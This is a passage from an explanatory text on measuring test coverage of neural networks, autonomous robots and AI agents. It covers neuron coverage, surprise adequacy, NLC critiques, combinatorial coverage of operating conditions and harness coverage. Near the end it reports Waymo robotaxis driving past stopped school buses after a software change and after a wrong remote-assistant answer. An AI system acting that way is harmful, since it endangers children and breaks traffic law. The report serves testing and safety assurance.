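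Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks, with a unit in one layer as the condition and a unit in the next as the decision. Two inputs cover the pair (a, b) if

```
a switches on or off between the two inputs,
every other unit in a's layer stays as it was, and
b switches on or off.
```

From the picture of the pale coat to the picture of the empty pavement, unit 3 switches off while units 1 and 2 stay the same. In the next layer, unit 5 switches on and unit 6 switches off. The two pictures therefore cover the pairs (3, 5) and (3, 6), which is 2 of the 9 pairs, or 22%. This is also the maximum, because units 1, 2 and 4 never switch as long as there is any outline, so no picture can cover the other seven pairs.

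This version avoids the huge number of on/off patterns that makes full MC/DC infeasible on a large ReLU network, because the number of pairs of units to cover grows only with the number of connections. It still takes a lot of computation, because each test is a pair of inputs, and 10,000 pictures make about 50 million pairs. Some variants count a large enough change in a unit's output, even if the unit doesn't switch, but the developer then has to choose the threshold.

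### Surprise adequacy

Another approach is to compare each test with the training data. Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced surprise adequacy in a 2019 paper. In one version,

```
surprise of x = −log(average of K(v(x) − v(xi)) over all training inputs xi)
```

Here v(x) is the list of outputs of one layer's units for input x. K is a bell-shaped function that is highest when two lists are identical and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows.

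Suppose the layer consists of unit 6 alone, the four training pictures gave outputs of 0, 0, 7 and 8, and K(z) is exp(−z²/2). A new picture with an output of 7.5 is close to two of the training pictures and has a surprise of 0.8. The picture of the woman in the dark coat, with an output of 2.7, is far from all four and has a surprise of 4.3. To get a coverage figure, the tester divides the range of surprise values from 0 to some limit into segments and counts those that the tests reach. With five segments and a limit of 5, these two pictures fall in the first and last, so coverage is 40%.

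With these settings, surprise adequacy is higher for the picture on which the robot fails. But the ranking depends on the width of the bell K, which is also a setting. If K is five times as wide, surprise falls to 0.29 for the picture of the woman and 0.42 for the familiar picture, so the familiar picture becomes the more surprising one.

### A measure without thresholds

Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a measure in 2023 that needs no such settings. Their neural coverage, or NLC, depends on how widely the units' outputs spread across the test suite. For one unit, the spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For two units it is the covariance, which is large when their outputs rise and fall together or in opposite directions. For a layer with m units,

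```
NLC of the layer = (1 / m²) × sum of |covariance of i and j| over all i and j
NLC of the network = sum over all layers
```

where the covariance of a unit with itself is its variance.

For the six-unit network, the first two pictures give an NLC of 18.5. Adding the woman's picture lowers it to 13.8, because the units' outputs for her picture mostly lie between those for the other two, which reduces the spread. A team guided by NLC would conclude that adding the one test that reveals a failure had made its test suite worse.

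*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this objection, arguing that coverage should never fall when a test is added, because the new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. In its example, two tests drive a unit to +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the new tests may be interesting borderline cases. Threshold-based coverage cannot fall in this way, because a unit counts as covered once any test has activated it.

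Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and suggested updating NLC only when a test raises it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, NLC is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, NLC rises to 25 and then to 62.5, and all four tests count.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of the tests affects NLC on real networks by feeding the same test pictures to three networks in 20 random orders. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the lowest NLC was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A team that found a 5% difference in NLC between two test suites on ImageNet could not tell whether it came from the tests or from their order.

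NLC also has no upper limit, so no value of it means that testing is complete. Although it adds up all the layers, the last one contributed more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. Similarly, 97% of the six-unit network's NLC comes from the second layer, because the numbers there are bigger.

Adding up the covariances also loses information about which units vary together. Kim and colleagues give two tables of covariances for three units, and the absolute values add up to 16 in both. In the first table, the first unit varies with the second and the second with the third. In the second table, only the first and third units vary together. They suggest using the determinant instead, a single number that reflects the volume the outputs occupy. It is 56 for the first table and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that this would not fix the other problems. For a single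 unit, the determinant is the variance, so it would still drop from 100 to 62.5.

Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped to devise surprise adequacy, a rival measure. But anyone can check the arithmetic behind their objections.

### What an unexercised unit can hide

All of these measures extend an argument about ordinary code to neural networks. A test that never executes a line cannot reveal a fault in it. Similarly, in a ReLU network, a test that never activates a unit cannot reveal a fault in the parameters that carry the unit's output to the next layer. Unit 2 is always zero, so changing its three outgoing parameters, −7, 6 and 4, would not change any test result. If a unit is inactive throughout testing but activates in the rain, the tests provide no evidence about its effect in the rain.

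The inference from an activated unit back to the situation tested is much weaker, because nobody decides what a unit should respond to. Pei and colleagues illustrate their argument with units labelled "nose" and "red", but add in a footnote that one cannot always match a unit to a particular feature. A tester who has activated unit 5 therefore can't say which situation the test dealt with, or what unit 5 should have output.

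Errors may also depend on combinations of units. In the same illustration, a network misclassifies a face with a red nose, such as a clown's, as a car. Random tests would rarely include such a face. Full neuron coverage of the "nose" and "red" units does not require one either, because an ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second. Covering combinations of units would mean tracking far more cases. One of the driving networks that Pei and colleagues tested has 1,560 units, which form about 1.2 million pairs, each with up to four combinations of on and off.

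Finally, unusual activations do not always indicate an error. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may drive many units beyond their training range and still get a p of 0.95. The network can also fail without unusual activations in units 5 and 6, which determine the score. It fails on the woman in the dark coat even though the outputs of these units for her picture lie between those for the other two pictures.

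### Coverage and errors

Early tests of neuron coverage were discouraging. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2020 paper by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. In the same year, Yan and colleagues studied whether coverage correlates with a network's quality, and later reviews list their paper among those that found the correlation insufficient. Both studies predate NLC and most work on large language models, so their results may not apply to newer measures and networks.

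In a more recent study, Ren and colleagues tested seven measures, including NLC, on language models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One contained noise, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answer unchanged, and the other contained a similar alteration, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made the answer wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the versions that caused wrong answers should increase it more than the others.

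Erroneous texts increased coverage only slightly more than noisy ones did. Averaged over all the measures, they added 0.32% more coverage, though the paper also gives the difference as 0.28%. Noisy texts raised neuron boundary coverage by 19 to 22 percentage points, depending on the type of model, and erroneous texts raised it by 20 to 22. Almost all of the increase therefore came from the texts being new, whether or not the model got them wrong.

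A few of the differences were larger than the average. On GPT-type models with a threshold of 0.75, noisy texts added 1.9 percentage points of neuron coverage and erroneous texts added 4.1, a statistically significant difference over five repetitions. The researchers also averaged each unit's output over all the words in a text, which may have hidden a brief reaction to one misspelt word. Some version of these measures might therefore separate errors from noise better, but no version now in use does it well enough for a tester to infer errors from a rise in coverage.

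Most of this research has used adversarial inputs as its examples of errors. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary mistakes, where nobody has tampered with the input, have received little attention. These mistakes matter most for the robot, since the woman did not choose her coat to deceive the network.

They also argue that coverage and the ability to find faults differ, even in principle. A suite of only rare cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. To show that the two can diverge, they tested 101 versions of a network with planted training mistakes. The original test pictures detected 44 of the faulty versions. Pictures with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better, but it casts doubt on Yuan and colleagues' treatment of such pictures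 as a weak test suite.

### Coverage and diversity

Coverage works better as a measure of how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample of them. A good measure should rank the originals first, then the larger of the two repetitive suites, then the smaller. The measures produced this ranking in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model. A measure unrelated to diversity would do so in only five or six, because three suites can be ranked in six ways. On translation and summarisation, the ranking was correct in 18 of 22 combinations.

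A second comparison used one suite of 2,500 texts from a single category, such as sports news, one of 5,000 texts from the same category, and one of 5,000 texts split equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. Most exceptions in the two comparisons involved NLC or a threshold so low that coverage was close to 100% from the start.

The first comparison, whose design Ren and colleagues took from Yuan and colleagues, depends on a ranking that Kim and colleagues dispute. Kim and colleagues made a suite of noisy copies of 100 pictures and compared its pattern of unit outputs with that of the full test set. The two patterns were very similar when they drew the 100 pictures at random, but the difference was almost 200 times as large when they took all 100 from one cluster of similar pictures. A suite of noisy copies can therefore be nearly as varied as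 the original, judged by the network's unit outputs, and a measure that ranks the two equally is not necessarily wrong. The second comparison is safer, because two categories are plainly more varied than one.

### Choosing and generating tests

The case for these measures rests mainly on such practical uses. Suppose a robot has recorded a million pictures and the reviewers have time to label 5,000. Choosing pictures that add coverage should give them a more varied set than labelling one week's recordings from the same street. The choice requires no labels, which is an advantage because labelling takes the most work. Ren and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it. The method would also have to do better than random selection, which takes almost no effort and preserved most of the variety in the experiment with 100 pictures.

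A second use is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The robot could compute the surprise of each picture as it drives, and slow down when the surprise is high. This might have helped with the woman in the dark coat. But the results on noise suggest many false alarms, since harmless alterations pushed units outside their training range almost as often as harmful ones did.

Coverage can also guide test generation, as in DeepXplore. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by randomly replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They then repeated the process, but altered a new text further only if it had raised coverage.

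| Guidance | Texts that made the model err, out of 10,000 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

Using all three measures together raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but the counts support the higher figure. That gain means 29% more errors from the same number of texts, which is useful for testing. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than no guidance, a difference that could be due to chance, since two runs of the same random method could easily differ by 50.

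Despite their criticism, Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can be useful for guiding test generation. A measure used this way only has to help find more errors than random search would, which one can check by counting the errors. It doesn't need an upper limit or a meaning in percentage terms.

### How often each input occurs

None of these measures weights an input by how often it occurs in use. Suppose the team tests the six-unit network on 9,999 pictures of empty pavements and one of a pale coat, and then on 5,000 of each. Neuron coverage is 83% and coverage of the pairs is 22% both times. NLC does depend on the proportions in the test suite, but for a single unit it is highest when half the tests lie at each extreme, and there is no reason to expect the inputs a robot receives in use to be split that way.

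Surprise adequacy comes closest to taking frequency into account, because it estimates how common a pattern of outputs was in training. But the coverage figure derived from it counts each segment once, however many inputs fall into it. Training pictures are also rarely a fair sample of the streets where the robot will work. Developers often deliberately add pictures of rare and dangerous situations, which improves the network but makes those situations look more common than they are.

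The robot's coverage is therefore the same in the dry town and the wet one, although the robot is about 15 times more likely to fail in the wet one. Unlike code coverage, the network's coverage will usually change if the developers install a different parameter file. But a network that detects more people in the rain may have higher or lower neuron coverage than the old one.

An operator who moves the robot to the wet town could still record a week of pictures there and compute the surprise of each. If many are far more surprising than the pictures from the dry town, the failure rate measured there probably no longer applies. To find the new rate, somebody has to go through the encounters in the wet town and count how often the robot failed to brake.

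## Coverage of operating conditions

Testers can also list the situations in which the system has to work and measure how many of them the tests have included, without examining the inside of the program or its network. For the robot, an entry might be "adult in a dark coat, rainy night, unlit street". Anyone can understand such an entry, unlike unit 5 of the network, which nobody can interpret.

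The list usually starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which developers intend an autonomous system to work. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, gives a common definition in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo. It includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The robot's domain might be the pavements of both the dry town and the wet town, at any hour and in any weather except ice.

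*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) distinguishes three measures of coverage. Requirements coverage measures how many of the written requirements the tests have checked. Scenario coverage is the share of a fixed list of sequences, such as changing lanes or following another car, that has been tested. Situation coverage is the share tested of all the situations the vehicle can face, where a situation includes the vehicle's internal condition as well as its surroundings.

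Requirements coverage, scenario coverage and situation coverage can differ a lot for the same tests. If a robot's requirements say "brake for anyone within four metres", a single test at noon covers that requirement. The same test covers one scenario, "a person steps out from behind a van", but only a tiny part of the situations in which that could happen. Of the 26 studies that Tahir and Alexander reviewed, all published by August 2019, 12 used requirements coverage, 8 scenario coverage and 6 situation coverage.

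### From a list of conditions to a percentage

To measure coverage of the robot's domain, its team first lists the conditions that might affect braking: light, weather, paving, type of street, number of people, age of the nearest person, clothing, movement, whatever partly hides the person, and the robot's own speed. The team then divides each condition into values. Light might be day, dusk, lit night or unlit night. With ten conditions and four values each, the number of full combinations is

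4 × 4 × … × 4 (ten times) = 1,048,576

Ten conditions with four values each give about a million possible encounters. That is too many to stage, so testers usually settle for covering every pair or triple of values. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three, each with 64 combinations, which makes 7,680 triples.

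Each test sets a value for all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen. Finally, the team runs the tests and divides the number of combinations reached by the number possible. This fraction falls sharply as the combinations get larger. Fifty tests with values chosen at random would on average reach about 96% of the pairs, 54% of the triples and 0.005% of the full combinations.

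Testers count pairs and triples of conditions because failures often need more than one condition. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* cites data in which interactions of two or more factors caused a significant number of software failures. In slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak give examples from driving. One camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that involved two factors. In another case, sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun.

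The team can exclude impossible combinations. In a small example by Cheng and colleagues, one exclusion rule reduces the possible combinations from 27 to 21, which raises coverage from 3/27 to 3/21 without any new data. A rule that excludes combinations that can occur therefore raises the figure while hiding a gap. For example, ruling out falling snow on dry paving removes one pair, 32 triples and 65,536 full combinations, even though snow does fall on dry paving in the first minutes of a snowfall.

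### Four tests and the pairs they miss

In their slides, Kuhn and colleagues work through an example with four yes-or-no conditions and four tests. The version below replaces their lettered conditions with ones from the robot's streets.

| Test | Night | Rain | Dark coat | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

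| Combinations of | Reached | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Two conditions | 19 | 24 | 79% |
| Three conditions | 15 | 32 | 47% |
| All four conditions | 4 | 16 | 25% |

Every value has occurred, so checking the conditions one at a time reveals no gaps. Five pairs of values are missing: night with rain, night with a dark coat, night with an adult, rain with a pale coat, and dry weather with a dark coat. The woman the robot failed to notice was an adult in a dark coat on a rainy night, so her encounter contains three of these pairs. No single test can cover more than three, and only two other encounters cover three. If the team chose her encounter as its next test, pair coverage would rise to 22 / 24, or 92%, and the test would reveal the failure. Neither code coverage nor neuron coverage pointed the team to this encounter.

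NIST suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system's tests are adequate, because structural measures such as code coverage don't apply to many learned components. That seems too strong, since testers can also draw situations at random from real use and count the failures. But a list of untested input combinations is more useful for deciding what to test next than any measure derived from a neural network's units.

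### Comparing training data with the field of use

Developers can compare two sets of data in the same way. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing (2022)* defines a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage. Applied to training data and data from the field, it is

```
            combinations in the field data but not in the training data
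difference = -----------------------------------------------------------
                        combinations in the field data
```

A difference of 0 means that the training data contained every combination found in the field, and 1 means that it contained none of them.

In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison as a way to predict how well a model will perform on new data. Kuhn and colleagues describe the result for models that decided whether a satellite picture contained an aeroplane. The researchers used 21,151 pictures from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, and described each picture by 12 features with three ranges per feature. A model trained on the southern set did worse on northern pictures, but a model trained on the smaller northern set showed no such drop on southern pictures.

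The pairs of feature values in the pictures may explain this result, which is surprising if more data is always better. About 12% of the pairs in the northern pictures never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern ones. The southern model was therefore tested on more combinations that were absent from its training data.

The explanation is neat, but it covers only one case and was found after the fact. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error (2023)* reports that the link between combinatorial coverage metrics and classification errors depends on the data set. The paper addresses this by learning a new representation in which inputs of different classes lie further apart. On six public data sets, this widened the gap between the coverage differences of correctly and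 incorrectly classified inputs. The drawback, presumably, is that a combination of learned features no longer corresponds to a condition a tester can stage, such as rain at night. NIST (2021) presented its software for these comparisons as research tools and left later work to determine which are useful for assurance.

The robot's operator could record a week of encounters in the wet town and compute how they differ from the training pictures. Unlike code coverage, this difference may well change with the town. But it depends only on whether a combination occurred, not on how often. If the training set has a single picture of a rainy night, the pair "night, rain" counts as seen. The difference can then be zero in both towns, although the robot is 15 times more likely to fail in the wet one.

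### Differences inside a cell

A combination of values is often called a cell, and a cell counts as covered once one test falls into it. This makes sense if all the situations in a cell are alike, an assumption testers call the uniformity hypothesis. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, illustrate it with a car's brakes and a cell for speeds from 30 to 80 km/h. Under the hypothesis, a test at 35 km/h gives the same result as one at 72 km/h. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs more than four times as much distance at 72 km/h as at 35 km/h.

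For learned components, they replace the hypothesis with a weaker one, that every situation in a cell has the same probability of failure. The team keeps dividing cells until that seems true. The robot's cell "adult, rainy night" needs dividing because the network detects people in pale coats and misses those in dark ones. Dividing it by coat color solves this, but detection may also differ between wool and shiny nylon, or between people under a lamp and people beside one. Finer values also add work. Using eight values per condition instead of four increases the robot's 720 pairs to 2,880. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, admits that it is hardly possible to refine cells systematically with realistic resources.

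The coverage figure does not change after the first test in a cell, but one test provides little information about the probability of failure, even if the cell is perfectly uniform. In an example by Wiesbrock and Großmann, a developer claims that a system fails in 5% of cases, give or take half a percentage point. Checking this claim within one cell takes at least 9,326 tests, even with fairly lax limits on the chance of a wrong verdict.

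Tests in a simulator and tests on the street also fall into the same cells. Of the studies in Tahir and Alexander's review, 23 used only simulation, two used simulation and hardware, and one used only hardware. The simulations generally had low fidelity, and the reviewers recommend more work with hardware because it can expose faults that a simulation cannot. A simulated rainy night might have falling drops but no headlights glaring off wet paving, and that glare could hide the woman from the network. The team could then report full coverage of rainy nights without having tested what makes them difficult. To catch this, the team could repeat a sample of the simulated tests on a real street and check whether the robot passes and fails the same ones.

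### Common and rare cells

Ordinary combinatorial coverage gives every cell equal weight. If the robot's tests are split evenly between day and rainy nights, its average failure probability over the tests is

0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000505, or about one in 2,000

This is wrong for both towns. The true figure is about one in 50,000 in the dry town and one in 3,300 in the wet one. Similarly, the percentage of combinations left untested does not directly measure the remaining risk, because an untested pair such as "night, rain" may make up 1% of encounters or 30%.

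Cheng and colleagues let experts give each value a weight, which determines how many data points a cell needs. Suppose the robot's team gives night and rain a weight of 3, and day and dry weather a weight of 1, and multiplies the weights. A dry day then needs one picture, a dry night three, a rainy day three and a rainy night nine, or 16 in total. A set with plenty of pictures of the other three combinations but none of rainy nights scores 7 / 16, or 44%. With equal weights, it would score 3 / 4, or 75%. The weights direct effort to what the experts consider important, but importance is a judgement, and the score still doesn't estimate how often the robot fails.

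Wiesbrock's report, published in September 2026, attaches probabilities to the cells instead. Its example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86%. If the developer has promised 90%, the first tester accepts the program and the second rejects it. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a randomly chosen cat or dog there is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

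The team can apply the same correction to old test results after assigning each test to its cell. The cell probabilities are in effect an operational profile, based on street conditions instead of the types of call in Musa's telephone example.

The probabilities are difficult to specify because conditions depend on one another. Suppose it rains during 10% of the robot's encounters and 40% of encounters happen at night. If rain is equally likely at any hour, 4% of encounters fall on rainy nights. If rain is twice as likely at night as during the day, the share is 5.7%. Listing a probability for every combination of ten conditions would be impractical. Wiesbrock's method requires only the frequency of each individual value and a formula for each known dependence, such as fewer pedestrians in the rain. An algorithm then computes a complete set of probabilities consistent with these inputs. He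 demonstrates the modelling on self-driving trains, with weather, tracks, signals and road crossings.

Some experimental evidence supports weighting. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on photographs, using test sets that covered all pairs, triples or four-way combinations of values, and random samples of equal size. The combinatorial sets did not reproduce the detector's known accuracy. Their second experiment used a network that recognised attributes of pedestrians, whose developers put its accuracy at about 95.5%. A test set that gave all values equal weight produced a clearly different figure. Matching the frequency of each value brought the result much closer, and modelling the dependences between values brought it closer still. It hardly mattered whether the frequencies came from the data or from the researchers' own estimates, which is encouraging for teams with imperfect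 statistics.

In both experiments, success meant agreement with the developers' accuracy, and in the second the researchers drew their test pictures from the training data. The experiments therefore show that a test set with the right proportions reproduces an average. The researchers did not examine which sets reveal more kinds of failure. A set that covers every triple may well be better at that, because it contains rare combinations that a random sample would miss.

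Weighting by frequency can also conceal a failure that affects few people. Wiesbrock describes a detector that must miss at most one person in 100 million. It could miss one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and meet the requirement on average if the two groups were equally large. He concludes that the requirement should hold for each group separately. The robot's team would need the same rule for wheelchair users. They might be one pedestrian in 200, so even a very high failure rate for them would barely change the average.

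### Estimating what nobody listed

Each of these percentages measures how much of the team's own list of conditions the tests covered. If nobody thought to list people on stilts, the tests can reach 100% without including any. Harel and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle in a factory yard that splashes people as it crosses a puddle, startles them by arriving silently, or gets caught in loose rope, which few lists of driving conditions would include.

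Records from operation give a way to estimate how much is missing. Suppose that reviewers go through 10,000 of the robot's trips and sort them by the strangest thing the robot met: a dog, a marching band, a mattress on the pavement. Some types occur hundreds of times. Thirty trips are the only ones of their type. The Good-Turing rule estimates the probability that the next trip will be of a type not yet seen:

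```
probability of a new type = types seen exactly once / number of trips
                          = 30 / 10,000
                          = 0.3%
```

I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If we set aside one of the 10,000 trips, its type will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 30 trips whose type occurs once. So if the next trip resembles one picked at random from the record, the chance that it is of a new type is about 30 in 10,000.

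A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would at first meet about three new types of trip daily. If one in ten of those trips ended in failure, the robots would fail on about one trip in 3,300, even if they never failed on a familiar type. The rule doesn't give the actual failure rate on new types, which may involve anything from a harmless inflatable snowman to a child lying on the ground.

The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the trips. If they recorded every detail, each trip would be the only one of its type and the estimate would be 100%, while if they wrote "delivery" every time, it would be zero. The types should therefore differ in ways that could plausibly affect the robot, which is again a matter of judgement. With only 30 single trips, chance alone could easily make the estimate wrong by a third or more. The rule also requires future trips to come from the same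 streets as past ones, so the team would have to start a new record in the wet town. Within those limits, the estimate allows for conditions missing from the team's list, which a coverage percentage does not.

### Kilometres, states and world models

Harel and colleagues call three familiar ways of judging tests insufficient for the next generation of autonomous systems: coverage of the code, checks of predetermined functions, and sheer volume, such as the number of miles driven. Volume is a poor guide because a robot that drives the same quiet street 500 times adds distance without meeting much that is new. (How many miles it would take to demonstrate a given level of safety is a separate, statistical question.)

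They want, as "a bare minimum", a practical way to measure coverage of the states of both the system and its environment. They add that the number or fraction of states covered will not be enough either. One reason, illustrated by the two towns, is that states differ in how often they occur and in how much harm a failure would do.

They include the system's own state because a vehicle can behave correctly even when it has misperceived its surroundings. In one of their examples, a tester places two posts slightly further apart than the vehicle is wide. The vehicle drives between them, either because it judged the gap correctly or because it failed to recognise one of the posts. To tell which, the tester needs to know what the vehicle perceived, as well as what was there and what the vehicle did.

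Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an agenda from October 2026, develop a similar idea. They propose that autonomous systems keep a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the scene such as "adult, three metres ahead, moving left, partly behind a van". Testers would then measure coverage at three levels:

- the objects, relations and changes in the world model that the tests have included
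- the known failure modes, rule violations and dangerous combinations of conditions
- the borders of safe operation, for example where the system's uncertainty nears its permitted limit or where it switches to a reduced mode

A test at the third level might gradually lower the light until p falls to 0.5 and check that the robot slows down as it becomes less certain. Such a test would probably have revealed the problem with dark coats.

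The agenda reports no measured results for these forms of coverage, and it acknowledges that errors in perception carry over into the world model. If the network misses the woman in the dark coat, the world model shows an empty pavement, and a coverage tool that relied on that model would record the scene as empty. The tool therefore needs a test oracle that does not depend on the network.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

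In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo robotaxi had failed to do so. According to NHTSA's letter, the vehicle came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus close to children getting off, and turned left around it.

In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account. Vehicles with a release dated 20 August sometimes stopped for a school bus, concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. The vehicles had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this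 problem before the August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | First known case: a vehicle slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Police and other authorities issue 12 citations that Waymo links to the behaviour |
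| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |

Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour.

A code coverage report could have shown whether the tests executed the lines that make a vehicle move out of the way of a bus. If they hadn't, that would have been a good reason to write more tests. But a test with a public bus pulling out could execute those lines, and a test with a stopped school bus could execute the lines that make the vehicle wait. Together these tests could bring coverage to 100% without any run in which a vehicle waiting for a school bus wrongly concluded that it was in the bus's way. The fix gave waiting for the school bus priority over moving aside. Coverage can't reveal a wrong order of priority, because the same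 lines can run whichever behavior has priority.

The coverage figure might not have changed with the August release either. The feature that misfired predated the release, and its lines could be as well covered afterward as before. The filing does not specify whether the new prediction method is learned. If it is a neural network, a single drive would probably execute nearly all the code that runs it.

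Coverage of situations comes closer to establishing reliability, depending on which situations are listed. A list of outside conditions would include a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out, and one successful test would cover it. But the failure occurred only when the software also classified the vehicle as blocking someone. A team that listed combinations of outside conditions and software states would have included this one. It would also have had to test that combination on the August release, since a pass on the previous release was no longer evidence. It would probably have had to repeat the test, because the vehicles drove on only in certain circumstances.

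The fix did not end the violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said that it believed its recent software changes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November cases may have involved vehicles that did not yet have the fix, but by Waymo's own dates, the vehicle in the December case had it.

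A case on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American accident investigation board, describes a clear, dry morning in Austin. An empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The cell "school bus, arm out, dry daylight" is about as easy as any in the domain, and the vehicle had handled it correctly until it received the answer. To include this failure, the list would need a condition for whether the remote assistant answers correctly.

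None of these reports gives a failure rate. Twelve citations would be one per 830 encounters if Waymo's vehicles met 10,000 stopped school buses while the faulty release was in use, and one per 8,300 if they met 100,000. The actual failure rate was higher in either case, because the first known event led to no citation. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks Waymo how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus.

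## Coverage and reliability of AI agents

In the delivery robot, a learned component supplies one number, p, and a hand-written rule decides whether to brake. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions. Suppose the company that operates the robots also runs an agent that answers customers. The agent has five tools, which are ordinary functions that its program runs when the model asks for them: look up a parcel, move a delivery, issue a refund, call a robot back, and send a message. In outline, the program looks like this:

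```
repeat:
    reply = model(instructions, conversation, list of tools)
    if reply asks for a tool:
        if the company allows it: result = output of the tool
        otherwise:                result = "refused"
        add result to the conversation
    otherwise:
        send reply to the customer and stop
```

Developers call everything except the model the harness, and this is the part that code coverage can measure. For most tests they replace the model with a script of fixed replies, which costs almost nothing to run and behaves the same way every time. Three scripted replies are enough to execute every line and take every branch of the outline above: a request for a permitted tool, a request for a forbidden tool, and a reply that ends the conversation. Coverage is then 100%, although the model has never run. As with the robot's network, switching to a worse model would not change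 the figure.

### How thoroughly developers test the harness

A real harness is much longer than this outline. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers had tested ten open-source agent systems. These include coding assistants, research tools and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent whose harness has over 196,000 lines. They found every place where a program receives output from a model and marked all the harness code that depends on that output, directly or indirectly. On average, this model-dependent code makes up 22% of a project's lines but 32% of its branches, probably because much of it decides what to do with a reply.

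| System | Lines covered, model-dependent code | Lines covered, whole project | Branches covered, model-dependent code | Branches covered, whole project | Mutation score, model-dependent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 72% | 83% | 61% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 57% | 62% | 49% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 60% | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 38% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 21% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
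| Average of all ten | 44% | 49% | 41% | 37% | 34% |

In eight of the ten systems, all except Kimi Code and Roo Code, line coverage is lower in the model-dependent code than in the whole project. Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers give this code too little attention. But branch coverage is higher in the model-dependent code in six of the ten systems, and on average. The figures better support the conclusion that developers have tested most of these programs thinly throughout.

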